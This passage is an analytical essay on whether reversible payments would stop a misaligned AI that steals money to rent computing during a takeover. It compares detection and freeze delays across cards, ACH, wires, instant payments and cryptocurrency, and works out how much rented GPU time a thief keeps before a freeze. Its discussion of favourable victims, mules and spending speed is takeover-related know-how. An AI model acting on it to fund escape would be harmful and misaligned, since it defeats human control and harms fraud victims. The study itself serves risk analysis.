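# Spending stolen money before it can be taken back: do reversible payments limit an AI that steals funds?

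## The claim that money spent quickly cannot be taken back

An AI takeover is the loss of human control over society to an AI system. Anyone who describes one has to explain how a program that starts with no property acquires some, and theft is a common answer. In these scenarios, a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, breaks into a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange and moves money to accounts it controls. It then spends the money on things it can use, which may be computing time, machinery, hired labour or political influence.

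The owner of stolen money may try to get it back. A bank that sent a transfer can ask the receiving bank to return it (a recall). A cardholder can dispute a charge, after which the card system takes the money back from the merchant (a chargeback). A court can also order repayment. These are all forms of reversal. If reversal usually happened before the thief had used the money, theft would be a poor way for an AI to gain power. The standard reply is that a thief who has already run the computers or paid the workers no longer needs the payment to stand. Which side is right depends largely on how long it takes to reverse a payment, compared with how long it takes to spend the money and use what it buys.

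### Theft in the takeover scenarios

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) gives the most detailed popular version of the claim, in a fictional account of human extinction. In it, a company called Galvanic releases its AI, Sable, to corporate customers. Copies of Sable working inside those firms smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Sable then needs chips to run an unsupervised copy, and it could rent them from a commercial server farm as any AI startup does.

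Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways Sable could pay the rent. It could rob a poorly defended cryptocurrency exchange (they cite the theft of $1.46 billion from the Bybit exchange in 2025), or steal from banks with lax security or account holders who rarely check their balances. It could also blackmail people, or do honest remote work under a forged or stolen taxpayer number. Or it could do without money and take computing power directly from a firm that would not notice the loss. "One of these plans works; it doesn't matter which," they write. Sable ends up with 2,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, compared with the 200,000 that Galvanic first ran it on. The hidden copy is working by the Sunday after the corporate release.

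The book never says definitely that stolen money paid for the chips, although retellings tend to be more definite. SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says at one point that Sable finances the cluster through cryptocurrency theft and blackmail. On the book's website, the answer to *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a slow, comprehensible story that would show how many options an escaped AI has. They also say in the book that the ending is the story's only prediction. The few days that Sable needs are therefore a storytelling choice and aren't evidence of how fast such a purchase could go.

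In a 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, AI risk researcher Carl Shulman gave theft a smaller role. He described an early phase in which AIs have great cognitive ability but almost no physical equipment, so they start with activities that mainly require knowledge, such as stealing money. He observed that North Korea already steals for revenue, with cyber capabilities far below those of the United States or China, and said an AI could use the proceeds to pay people for physical tasks. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that the financial system is full of delays and regulations and that a physical person has to open a bank account. Shulman narrowed his claim without disputing the delays. He said nobody will build "a nation-scale military by stealing tens of billions of dollars", but an AI could still contact people electronically and hire them, including criminals, under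 false pretenses.

In a November 2024 post reproduced by Longterm Wiki, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined "rogue replication", in which AI agents outside human control acquire hardware and run more copies of themselves on it. METR's staff at first expected revenue to be an obstacle. They changed their minds partly because of business email compromise, a fraud in which someone impersonates a supplier or an executive to persuade a firm to send money to the wrong account. METR estimated that agents that captured 5% of that market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and saw no decisive barrier to growth into the equivalent of thousands or millions of human workers. Much of this fraud uses bank transfers, which victims can try to recall, so the estimate depends on how much of the money the thief keeps.

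In each of these scenarios, the AI breaks in, takes the money, buys something and uses it. The scenarios focus mostly on the break-in, whereas payment reversal bears on the theft and the purchase.

### Three positions on reversal

No known published text works out the reversal objection for AI in detail. The closest is *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025), which argues that cryptocurrency in the hands of AI agents creates dangers that ordinary money does not. Ordinary money has to pass through banks, which can monitor or halt a transaction, freeze the accounts involved, and often reverse a payment afterwards. A blockchain, the shared ledger on which a cryptocurrency runs, has no operator with those powers, so when an AI steals funds there, "no entity will have the power to undo it." This contrast depends on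 the assumption that reversal and freezing do restrain a thief who uses banks.

They qualify this claim themselves. Issuers of the main stablecoins (cryptocurrencies pegged to a currency such as the dollar) can freeze selected funds, exchanges that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money can refuse a customer, and the Ethereum blockchain has rolled back its ledger at least once. An AI that stole cryptocurrency would thus face fewer limits than one that robbed a bank, but it would still face some.

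The rest of the argument that reversible payments would limit an AI that steals funds has to come from research on payment fraud by humans. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) ask why criminals, who hold the banking passwords of a great many people, do not simply empty the accounts. They answer that emptying an account irreversibly is extremely hard, because the account holder can always repudiate a transfer made with a stolen password, and a transfer that nobody can repudiate generally requires more than a password to start.

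Thieves get around reversals by using money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Suppose a thief sends $5,000 from a victim's account to a mule who has answered an advertisement for a work-from-home job. The mule withdraws the money and forwards it in cash. When the victim complains, the bank reverses the original transfer and takes $5,000 from the mule's account. The victim gets the money back, but the thief keeps the cash and the mule loses $5,000. Florêncio and Herley argue that the thief has in effect robbed the mule.

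This result supports the objection less than it first appears to, because the thief in the example still got paid even though reversal worked perfectly. Reversal limits how much a thief can take by making each theft depend on a mule, a willing and usually deceived person. A companion paper, *Phishing and Money Mules*, concludes that the bottleneck in online fraud is recruiting mules, not stealing credentials. An AI that was much better than human criminals at breaking into accounts would therefore gain little from that skill alone. It could recruit more mules if it were also much better at persuading strangers to do odd jobs, an ability that Shulman's scenario relies on.

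The finding is also limited because Florêncio and Herley based it on Regulation E, a Federal Reserve rule that protects American consumers. *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012) recounts the security journalist Brian Krebs's objection to their conclusions. In his view, the main victims of stolen banking credentials are small and mid-sized businesses, which have to bear their own losses. An AI seeking large sums would have reason to prefer business accounts to household ones, and the consumer guarantee does not cover business accounts.

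People who think that fast spending defeats reversal mostly leave their argument implicit. It is roughly that a bank that reverses a payment on Tuesday cannot undo computing that already ran on Monday, so an AI needs only to choose purchases that arrive quickly and victims who are slow to notice. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this argument when they describe account holders who rarely check their accounts. Marino and Juels warn that a rogue AI trading quietly on a blockchain might escape notice until it is too late. None of them compares how long a theft stays hidden with how long a purchase takes to arrive, so the position is plausible but so far untested.

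A third group would say that the dispute matters little because an AI could get computing power without stealing money. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky supposes that developers have trained an AI with roughly human abilities. The computing power that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. Copies skilled in software engineering and quantitative trading could earn money and use it to buy or rent more hardware. Human allies could rent servers for them. The AIs might also stay on their developer's machines and pretend to do useful work. Shulman likewise thought that an AI that had taken over the servers it runs on would have good reason to stay there while people kept building more. Stealing computing power directly is already an ordinary crime. The security vendor GajShield, in *Attackers steal METR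 API key and consume AI credits*, puts the usage that thieves ran up on one stolen access key at about $600,000.

This third position seems correct as a reply to the broad claim that reversible payments would prevent a takeover, because reversal closes at most one of several routes to money. It gives weaker support to the idea that theft is unimportant, because the routes differ in speed. Wages and trading profits build up over time, and employers and brokers want to know whom they are dealing with, while a successful theft delivers a large sum at once. Theft therefore matters most for an AI that has little time, perhaps because its developers may soon discover what it has done. For such an AI, much depends on what it can do in the hours before the money is frozen.

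### The three intervals

Take the moment of the theft as time zero. The *detection lag*, D, is the time until the victim or a bank notices. The *freeze delay*, F, runs from that point until someone actually stops the money, the account or the order. The *conversion time*, C, is the time from the theft until the thief has received what the money was spent on. A purchase succeeds if

C < D + F.

An invented case shows how much the kind of purchase matters. At six o'clock on a Friday evening, an AI steals $60,000 from a small company. The bookkeeper notices the missing money at nine on Monday morning, so D is 63 hours. She calls the bank, and the bank contacts the firm that received the payment. That firm suspends the customer's account at two in the afternoon, so F is 5 hours and the suspension comes 68 hours after the theft.

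If the AI spent the money on rented computing at $500 an hour and had it running within two hours, it received 66 hours of use, worth $33,000. The suspension saved the other $27,000. If it ordered a $60,000 server with a ten-day delivery, C was 240 hours, so the seller canceled the order a week before delivery and the AI got nothing. If the bookkeeper had been away for three weeks, the AI would have received everything it paid for in either case.

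The rented computing complicates the condition because the seller delivers and bills computing time as the customer uses it, so the purchase does not succeed or fail as a whole. The thief gets computing from the start of service until the freeze, a period of D + F minus the set-up time, unless the money runs out first. Earlier detection shortens that period without eliminating it. If the bookkeeper had looked at the account at nine on Saturday morning, the AI would still have had 18 hours of computing, worth $9,000. In this example, a faster bank matters much less than an earlier look at the account, because halving the freeze delay would save only $1,250.

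In the condition above, the freeze delay F includes several steps and ends only when the rented machines stop. A bank may take back the payment while the machines keep running, because stopping them is the seller's job. The forum post *How do you shut down an escaped model?* asks whether the administrators of Amazon's cloud service would respond reasonably to a caller who knew that a rogue AI was running on it, and whether they would have the legal right to act if they agreed to.

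Mules and cryptocurrency can lengthen F much further. If a mule receives the stolen transfer and pays the seller with clean money, the bank takes the money back from the mule, and the seller receives no notice. F then has no end unless an investigator traces the payment to the seller. D and F also vary between thefts, and the thief cannot know them in advance, so the useful quantity is the probability that D + F exceeds C for a given type of purchase.

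### Repaying the victim and stopping the thief

The objection from reversal is appealing partly because it conflates the victim recovering the money's value with the thief losing the use of what the money bought, though either can happen without the other.

Suppose the bank in the invented case recovers the entire $60,000 from the computing firm. The small company has lost nothing, but the AI has still had its 66 hours of computing, and the computing firm is left with $33,000 of unpaid usage. Under Regulation E, American consumers likewise get their money back after a password theft whether or not anyone has caught the thief. The reverse happens when a stablecoin issuer freezes stolen coins. The thief can no longer spend them, but the freeze alone doesn't return them to the owner, who may wait a long time.

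In a takeover scenario, whether the thief loses the money matters more than whether the victim is repaid. Most payment protections exist to repay victims, so the figures that banks and police publish on recovered funds don't necessarily show how much thieves lost. If the bank found the money unspent in the receiving account, the thief lost exactly what the victim regained. If the refund came from the bank's own funds, from a money mule or from a merchant who had already delivered the goods, it is not evidence that anyone stopped the thief.

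## How a stolen payment is reversed, and when it no longer can be

The freeze delay depends heavily on how the thief moved the money. A *payment rail* is a system that moves money, such as a card network or a wire service, and each rail has its own rules for undoing a payment. On some rails the victim's bank can take the money back on its own, while on others it has to ask the receiving bank, which may refuse. Every rail has a point of *finality*, after which the system will not undo a payment, although the receiving bank may still agree to return the money, or a court may order it to.

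How easily a payment can be reversed also depends on who starts it. In a debit, the recipient takes money from the payer's account, as a gym does with a monthly fee. In a credit, the payer's bank sends the money on the payer's instructions. Payment rules protect account holders well against debits they never agreed to, but much less well against credits. A thief who controls someone's account, or who tricks a firm into paying the wrong supplier, usually steals by credit.

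### Cards

A cardholder who finds a charge she did not make disputes it with the bank that issued her card. That bank refunds her and recovers the money from the merchant's bank, which deducts it from the merchant's account. The merchant can contest this reversal, called a chargeback, with evidence that the cardholder made the purchase. Card networks set the deadlines, which generally run to months. Florêncio and Herley note that American rules limit the cardholder's loss from credit-card fraud to $50.

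If the thief paid with a card online or by telephone, the merchant usually bears the loss. The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson complained in *Closing the Phishing Hole* (2007) that British banks had pushed the cost of this kind of fraud onto merchants. Each card has a credit limit, so an AI trying to steal millions would need many cards or a different payment method.

### Batch transfers

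The automated clearing house (ACH) is an American network through which banks exchange payments, including wages and household bills, in batches. It is slow by modern standards. The original service ran only on weekdays and took one to three business days to complete a transfer (Benton, 2025, *The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E, and Instant Payment Services*). Same-day service began in the 2010s.

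A consumer's bank can return an unauthorized debit within 60 days of its settlement, according to *Which 60 Days is It?* by Nacha, which writes the ACH rules. The 60 days are counted separately for each debit, so if a gym customer disputes six months of charges on July 5, the bank can return only those of May 7 and June 7. Returns for ordinary reasons, such as an empty account, have a limit of two banking days, according to WorkWave's guide for merchants, *ACH Transaction Guidelines*. The bank that submitted the debit has guaranteed that the account holder authorized it, so it bears the loss unless it can recover the money from its own customer. If the debit was from a business account, the account holder's bank has up to a year to claim on that guarantee, according to Nacha's *Limitation on Warranty Claims*.

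Stolen credits are harder to retrieve. The victim's bank has to request a return, and since April 2025 the receiving bank has had to report the status of that request within ten banking days. Flushing Bank's *Nacha Updates* explains that the receiving bank may return a payment it suspects is fraudulent but does not have to. The sender cannot simply reverse the payment, because Nacha lets the receiving bank send back an improper reversal. Ten banking days is two weeks, and the thief in the earlier example, who rents computers at $500 an hour, would spend the whole $60,000 in five days.

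New rules in 2026 make it more likely that a bank will stop a suspicious ACH payment. The first phase took effect on March 20, after Nacha concluded that the most significant threat to account holders had shifted from unauthorized debits to fraudulent credits (Nacha, 2026). Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* gives June 19 as the date for the second phase. A sending bank that spots a suspicious payment can stop processing it, check with the customer who ordered it, or ask the receiving bank to return or freeze the money, according to American Banker's *New Nacha fraud rules to take effect in 2026*. Receiving banks should look for warning signs, such as a sudden rush of payments through an account.

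These rules don't require banks to hold suspicious payments. PB&T Bank's *NACHA Rule Changes* says that banks need not do the monitoring before they process a payment. The rules also don't change who bears the loss. If a stolen credit isn't recovered, a consumer's bank normally has to refund the consumer, but a business normally has to absorb the loss itself. Another Nacha amendment will require receiving banks to make all ordinary ACH credits available by 9 a.m. on the day they settle, which gives banks less time to review them.

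### Wires

A bank wire carries a single payment, often a large one, and usually arrives the same day. Once the receiving bank has accepted it, the sending bank generally has no right to take it back and can only request its return by sending a recall. The recall works if the money is still in the receiving account and the receiving bank agrees to return it. That bank has reason to hesitate, because its customer may be entitled to the money. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* tells victims to ask their bank for a letter of indemnity along with the recall. In that letter, the sending bank promises to cover the receiving bank's losses if returning the money proves to be a mistake.

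When a recall fails, a business usually bears the loss itself, but banks have had considerable success in recovering stolen business money. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from small organizations, all reported by Brian Krebs, in which about $4 million of $5 million was recovered, or 79%. In the worst case, banks reversed $147,000 of $217,000, or 68%, and in the best they blocked or reversed all of the $110,000 taken from a charity. Five cases that reached a journalist are too few to give a general rate, and the roughly $1 million not recovered would still have paid for a lot of rented computing.

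### Instant payments

American banks have two instant payment systems. The Clearing House, a bank-owned company, started RTP in 2017, and the Federal Reserve started FedNow in 2023. Payments on both are irrevocable. According to Benton, both systems work around the clock, carry only credits, settle instantly, and (as of September 2025) allow up to $10 million per payment.

A victim's bank can still ask for the money back. The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2024) include a "return request" message and a separate message for sending a payment back. The receiving bank decides whether to send a return payment. In practice, recovery depends on that bank freezing the money before it moves on, according to *FedNow and Instant Payment Fraud* by the compliance software vendor Sanction Scanner. Any check meant to prevent the payment has to finish in the fraction of a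 second before settlement. One FedNow tool gives the sending bank information from across the network before it pays, according to FF News's *FedNow® Network Intelligence API Empowers Participants to Send Payments With Confidence* (2026).

Benton explains that if a thief makes an unauthorized FedNow transfer from a consumer's account and the consumer reports it in time, the sending bank must refund the consumer but has no right to recover the money from anyone. Businesses have no such guarantee, and consumers who sent the money themselves after a fraudster tricked them are in a weaker position than those whose accounts a thief broke into. The US Faster Payments Council, an industry group, has published principles for handling disputes over instant payments, but they do not specify who should bear the loss, according to The Paypers' *US Faster Payments Council issues instant payments fraud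 guidance*.

### Cryptocurrency

A blockchain has no receiving bank to send a recall to. Each computer in the network holds a copy of the ledger, and Marino and Juels explain that once a consensus of them has accepted a transaction, nobody can erase or change it. Only someone who controlled a majority of those computers could interfere. Blockchain payments therefore have no deadlines or grounds for reversal. The owner of the coins bears the loss, unless an exchange was holding them and chooses to reimburse the owner.

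The remaining controls are freezes by stablecoin issuers and checks by exchanges. Some exchanges check more strictly than others, and a thief who can pay a supplier directly in cryptocurrency may not need an exchange.

Marino and Juels also worry about smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that can pay a supplier automatically on delivery. A supplier who is guaranteed payment has less reason to care who the buyer is, so an AI could use such a contract to attract suppliers who would otherwise be wary of it. They call for research on safeguards, including reversible cryptocurrency transactions. Their paper discusses what AI agents could do and reports no case of an AI stealing coins and spending them so that no one could recover them.

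### The FBI's Financial Fraud Kill Chain

Besides the requests that banks can make of each other, the FBI has a procedure for getting stolen transfers frozen quickly, called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. Its 2025 results are the best available evidence on how often the procedure works.

1. The victim asks the sending bank for a recall and an indemnity letter, and files a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) that includes the banking details of the transfer.
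2. The FBI's Recovery Asset Team, which dates from February 2018, checks whether the case meets its criteria. If it does, the team sends the details to a known contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze on the account.
3. If the complaint shows that the money has already moved to another account, the team asks the next bank to freeze it as well. The FBI calls this the "second hop".
4. For money that has gone abroad, the team works with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the FBI's offices overseas and foreign police.
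5. Once the receiving bank has replied, the team contacts the FBI field office concerned.

The known contact at the bank can make a large difference. In August 2025, a group of home buyers wired more than $449,000 to a fraudster impersonating their attorneys. The buyers told their bank, and the real attorneys tried to reach the receiving bank but could not. After the buyers filed a complaint, the team contacted the receiving bank and learned that the full amount was still in the account and on hold, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*.

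In 2025 the team started the process in 3,900 incidents, in which thieves tried to take $1.164 billion. Banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%. The share was higher in domestic cases, where FBI figures show that banks froze 61% of $833 million. Subtracting the domestic cases from the totals leaves 326 international incidents, in which banks froze 52% of about $331 million.

Returning a frozen payment to its owner can take years. In January 2023, according to the Department of Justice, a fraudster posing as an investment manager got a workers' union in Massachusetts to send $6.4 million to the wrong account. The government filed its claim to the money in June 2024. In March 2025, more than two years after the theft, the U.S. Attorney's Office (2025) announced the final forfeiture of about $5.3 million. For a takeover scenario, however, the share of stolen money that is frozen is a more useful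 figure than the share returned.

A more serious problem is that the 58% covers only incidents that entered the process, which were 3,900 of roughly a million complaints to IC3. These involved about $298,000 on average, compared with $20,699 for the average complaint. Reported losses of all kinds came to $20.877 billion in 2025, so the frozen money equals about 3% of them. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the FBI, since more than half of those losses involved cryptocurrency and a freeze request needs a bank to receive it. Business email compromise is a fairer comparison because the money usually moves by bank transfer. Victims reported losing $3.05 billion to it, and the frozen money would equal only 22% of that even if all of it had been theirs.

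The 58% is also a share of money, so a few large recoveries can raise it a lot. Among victims aged 60 or over, whose cases were smaller, banks froze about half the money. For organizations in critical infrastructure, the share was 56% overall but ranged from 31% to 100% across sectors. The FBI also reports that a single account takeover can involve 50 or more simultaneous ACH transfers to different accounts at several banks. Each account needs its own freeze. An AI that could manage many accounts at once would be well suited to this kind of theft, though it would still need to get the accounts.

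One of the largest successes in the report began with a smaller fraud. In March 2025 an elderly buyer in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account while closing on a property. The FBI's team had the account frozen, then learned that its owner had also been scammed and had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The next month the team heard that a city government in Oregon had lost more than $6 million, and its records showed that the wire had gone to the same account. The earlier case had alerted the receiving bank, which questioned the wire with the sending bank, and the sending bank issued a recall.

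The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon's *United States Files Forfeiture Action to Recover $6.7 Million in Stolen Funds* (2025) gives the remaining details of the case. According to the government's complaint, someone posing as a contractor's employee changed the bank details in a payment system in February, and the victim, the City of Portland, reported the diverted payment in March. On April 16 the FBI seized $6,748,680 under a court warrant, and prosecutors then sued for forfeiture so that they could return the money. The recall alone therefore did not return it. The money was still in the account weeks after the thief had arranged the diversion, partly because of the earlier freeze there. A thief who had used a different account might have had time to move it.

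### Is it enough to trace the money?

Police can sometimes trace a payment to the thief even when nobody can reverse it. In a 2007 paper written at the Federal Reserve's invitation, Anderson argued that tracing matters less than people had assumed. His main evidence was eGold, an offshore payment service popular with people who stole banking passwords. According to the investigators, its real attraction was that nobody could revoke an eGold payment. They had first thought that thieves liked it because foreign police could not get at its records. But after a raid and many subpoenas, eGold began to cooperate, and although some thieves left, it remained their favorite. A gang could tolerate a payment being traced months later, since it could easily find someone disposable to collect the cash and take the blame.

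He also compared British banks, one of which accounted for £30 million of the £35 million that the country lost to phishing in 2006. That bank apparently recovered only about 60% of stolen money, while its competitors recovered 75–95%. Thieves could expect to keep about 40% of what they stole from its customers, compared with 5–25% at the other banks. If they chose their target for that reason, even partial reversal strongly affects where thieves steal.

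The comparison has weaknesses. The same bank had lax internal controls, which would have attracted thieves anyway, and a bank that suffers most of a country's phishing may recover less because its staff cannot keep up. Anderson also relied on figures from investigators and did not name the bank. The eGold evidence seems stronger to me than the recovery rates, because traceability changed in that case and most of the thieves stayed.

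Anderson proposed that banks treat every electronic payment from an individual's account as provisional for at least 90 days, so that people have time to check their statements. Anyone who needed certainty sooner could buy a guarantee. When he bought a car, he had paid his bank £40 for a draft that protected the dealer if the money turned out to be bad. A guarantee would cost more for immediate payment than for payment the next day, and more still for payments to destinations known to be used for moving stolen money out of reach. The United States has since built two payment systems in which every payment is immediate and irrevocable.

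Two practitioners replied to him. Roy DeCicco, a senior vice president at JPMorgan Chase, gave the banks' view in *Review and Commentary on "Closing the Phishing Hole"* (2007). He agreed that recovery mattered but said that banks gave equal priority to preventing fraudulent payments, using one-time codes, digital signatures and checks against industry databases before a payment became final. Rich Oliver, who managed retail payments for the Federal Reserve, argued in his own *Review and Commentary* that identity checks were still useful. He added that banks need finality as well as revocability to manage their own risk.

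DeCicco's reply is less reassuring if the thief is an AI unusually good at breaking in. Anderson had assumed that criminals would always control some customers' accounts, and such an AI would make that assumption more accurate. Stronger logins would also have done little for a victim like Portland, whose own staff sent the payment. Oliver's point about finality is harder to answer, because every extra day a bank can revoke a payment is another day the recipient cannot safely act on it. He thought the rules should place the loss on whoever could best prevent the fraud, and observed that banks became much more careful about which customers they took on once they had paid for a customer's bad debits.

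### Who is left with the loss

The earlier $5,000 example left out the mule's commission. Florêncio and Herley include it in their example of a $9,000 theft, in which the mule keeps $900 and forwards $8,100 to the thief. Once the bank has reversed the original transfer, the victim has lost nothing, the thief still has $8,100 and the mule has lost $8,100.

If the mule cannot pay, a bank is left with the debt. *Phishing and Money Mules* therefore compares allowing an irreversible transfer with making a loan. The customer's balance may look sufficient, but part of it could disappear if another bank reverses the payment that supplied it. The paper uses 30% as a plausible recovery rate from mules. A cautious bank can reduce the risk by asking the banks that sent the money whether the payments look genuine. This also shortens the detection lag, because a victim might otherwise take weeks or months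 to notice the theft.

Florêncio and Herley argue that thieves need mules because a password alone rarely lets anyone send money irreversibly and without a trace. If it did, a dishonest customer could move her savings to a secret account, report a theft and collect a refund under Regulation E, doubling her money. Banks guarantee these refunds and stay in business, so such transfers must be difficult. Like the rest of their paper, the argument covers only American consumer accounts. FedNow complicates it even there, since a bank may now owe a refund on a payment it cannot reverse. But a FedNow payment still ends in an account at an American bank, which has to know who its customer is and can freeze the money.

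A thief who starts with a reversible payment can keep something only if somebody accepts that payment and hands over something that can't be taken back. That person then tends to bear the loss, whether they are a mule who hands over cash or a merchant who delivers goods or services before the payment is safe from reversal. In the Security Pacific fraud, a man named Rifkin used a wire transfer to buy diamonds from a Russian broker. Anderson writes that it was one of the few such schemes to succeed, because Rifkin found a way to get value out of the banking system.

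Merchants who know that a payment can be reversed after delivery have good reason to delay shipment or screen the buyer. A seller who makes $100 profit on a $1,000 order loses $900 in costs if a bank reverses the payment after delivery, and needs nine honest orders to make it up. In explaining why banks should return unauthorized ACH debits promptly, Nacha mentions sellers who protect themselves with a "hold on funds or delayed shipment of merchandise." Few sellers could hold every order for the full 60 days in which a consumer's bank can return a debit, so most have to combine a shorter delay with some screening.

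Reversal therefore also hinders an AI thief indirectly, in a way that recovery statistics do not capture. Even if no bank caught a particular theft in time, sellers who had lost money to earlier thefts might refuse the AI's order or delay shipping it. The effect is strongest for card payments and ACH debits, where the seller's own money is at risk. It is much weaker for instant payments and cryptocurrency, because the seller can usually keep the payment, subject to any legal claim by the victim. An AI that stole from a bank account would have to buy cryptocurrency before it could pay with it, and an exchange that accepted a reversible payment would risk, like the mule, having that payment reversed after the coins were gone.

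## Buying computing time with stolen money

A seller who ships machines can hold an order for a few days while the payment settles, but a seller of computing time has less time to wait. Customers expect to start within minutes of ordering and often use the service before the first bill arrives. Rented computing is a *metered service*, meaning the provider bills by use, so a freeze saves only the unused hours, as in the earlier $60,000 example.

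This makes rented computing the strongest case for the view that fast spending defeats reversal. Computing is also what an escaped AI would probably need first, since it has to run somewhere. It is harder to say how much of a large theft the thief could use up before someone intervened, and that depends on how many machines it could rent at once.

### What $10 million buys

The price of renting a GPU depends heavily on the seller. In July, IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found that an H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, rented for as little as $1.38 an hour from small sellers and more than $12 from the largest cloud companies. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions with neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs). The median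 advertised price across 34 providers was $3.53. A new customer in a hurry would probably pay the advertised price, so the example here uses $3.53.

At that price, 1,000 GPUs cost $84,720 a day, and $10 million lasts 118 days. If the thief starts within minutes of the theft and a freeze comes three days later, the thief has used about $254,000, or 2.5% of the money. A bank or the provider can still stop the rest from being used.

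The only way to spend the money faster is to rent more GPUs or more expensive ones. With 20,000 GPUs, the bill is $1.69 million a day, so the money lasts just under six days and about half is left after three. On October 10, Amazon's cloud service charged $6.88 an hour for an H100 without a reservation, according to IntuitionLabs. At that price, renting 20,000 GPUs would use up the $10 million in about three days.

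| GPUs | Price per GPU-hour | Cost per day | $10 million lasts | Share used in three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $3.53 | $84,720 | 118 days | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | $6.88 | $165,120 | 61 days | 5% |
| 20,000 | $3.53 | $1.69 million | 5.9 days | 51% |
| 20,000 | $6.88 | $3.30 million | 3.0 days | 99% |

At $3.53 per GPU-hour, ten million dollars buys about 2.8 million GPU-hours, whether the thief uses them over four months on the smaller cluster or over six days on the larger one. The larger cluster lets the thief use more of them before the freeze.

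A thief who pays for computing time in advance can still lose the part that hasn't been used. Amazon sells prepaid reservations called Capacity Blocks, which IntuitionLabs lists at $5.97 per H100-hour, and a thief could in principle put the whole $10 million into them on the first day. A provider that learns the money is stolen can cancel the unused time and return the money paid for it, losing only a sale. Prepayment may even help the victim, because one identifiable company then holds the money instead of it moving on through a chain of accounts.

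Small thefts are much easier to use up. The fictional Sable runs on 2,000 GPUs, which would cost about $169,000 a day at the October price. The average theft in the FBI's 2025 freeze process, about $298,000, would pay for 42 hours of that. Using up $10 million in three days would take about 39,000 GPUs, and using up the $1.46 billion stolen from Bybit in the same time would take 5.7 million. A thief of cryptocurrency has less need to hurry, since no bank can recall the coins. But a thief who steals from banks would do better with many moderate thefts than with one enormous one, provided the thief can find machines to rent each time.

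### Could an unknown buyer rent 20,000 GPUs?

Amazon's page for its H100 machines describes clusters of up to 20,000 GPUs, according to IntuitionLabs. That is how many chips Amazon can connect together, and a new customer may not be able to get that many within a week.

*The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) is much less encouraging for a buyer. It comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry and also helps AI companies find machines to rent. In early 2026, the firm found that every type of GPU had sold out for on-demand rental, which requires no long commitment. Customers who already had on-demand machines were keeping them despite higher prices. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or the similar H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September. The price history in SemiAnalysis'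 *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* also lists on-demand H100s as sold out in February, March and April.

The shortage seems to have continued into the autumn. H100 rental prices had risen 35% since January and H200 prices 160%, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Ko's *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다* reports that an executive at Nebius, a neocloud, expected the industry to sell all the data center capacity due to open in 2027. Nebius has an interest in making that forecast, but the price rises are consistent with it. Some machines were on offer in October, since 34 providers were advertising prices, but the advertised prices don't show how many GPUs each provider had available or whether it would rent them to a stranger.

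Clusters of 20,000 or more chips are sold differently. SemiAnalysis describes deals for about 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, in which AI companies commit for four or five years and negotiate details such as storage and networking. Even for shorter contracts, from three months upward, providers typically want 25% of the price in advance. Renting 20,000 H100s for a year at the March contract price of $2.35 an hour would cost $412 million, with $103 million due before the rental began. A thief with $10 million could not pay that. A thief with $103 million could, but the money might be taken back before the rental started, a risk that renting by the hour avoids.

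Chinese sellers also want money up front. SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026) reports an offer to lease 64 machines, each with eight H200 GPUs, for five years. The seller asked for two months' deposit and two months' rent in advance, about 34 million yuan for the 512 GPUs.

An unknown buyer could therefore almost certainly not have rented 20,000 GPUs in one place at a few days' notice in 2026. Even 1,000 would have been difficult for someone who had trouble finding 64. A buyer could try to assemble them from many small providers. That would work reasonably well for running separate copies of an AI, which don't need to be in the same building, but badly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly over very fast connections.

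SemiAnalysis had also heard of customers subletting parts of clusters they had rented. If a thief rented from one of these customers, the company that owned the machines might not know who was using them. An investigator would then have to go through the middleman, which would lengthen the freeze delay.

A provider with a waiting list can refuse or drop a doubtful customer without leaving its machines idle. This safeguard is a side effect of the GPU shortage, and it could disappear if the shortage ends. Before late 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, providers had plenty of spare GPUs and competed on price to keep them busy. A provider in that position loses money by turning a customer away.

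### Two miners and their unpaid bills

At least two men have each obtained millions of dollars' worth of cloud computing by fraud, according to court records. Both used it to mine cryptocurrency, running computers that compete to verify blockchain transactions and earn new coins.

Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, impersonated Marc Merrill, co-founder of the games company Riot Games, whose personal details he had obtained on the dark web. Between November 2017 and January 2018 he charged about $5.2 million of Amazon computing to Merrill's American Express card and obtained about $250,000 more from Google, according to The Star's *S'porean jailed for using identities of two, including Riot Games co-founder* (2022). Amazon kept serving him after he failed to pay a $1.8 million bill. It suspended the account in January, after repeatedly emailing "Merrill" about payment without success, according to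 the Singapore Police Force's *Mined Over Matter* (2024). Police arrested Ho about 20 months later, in September 2019. He pleaded guilty and received ten years in jail.

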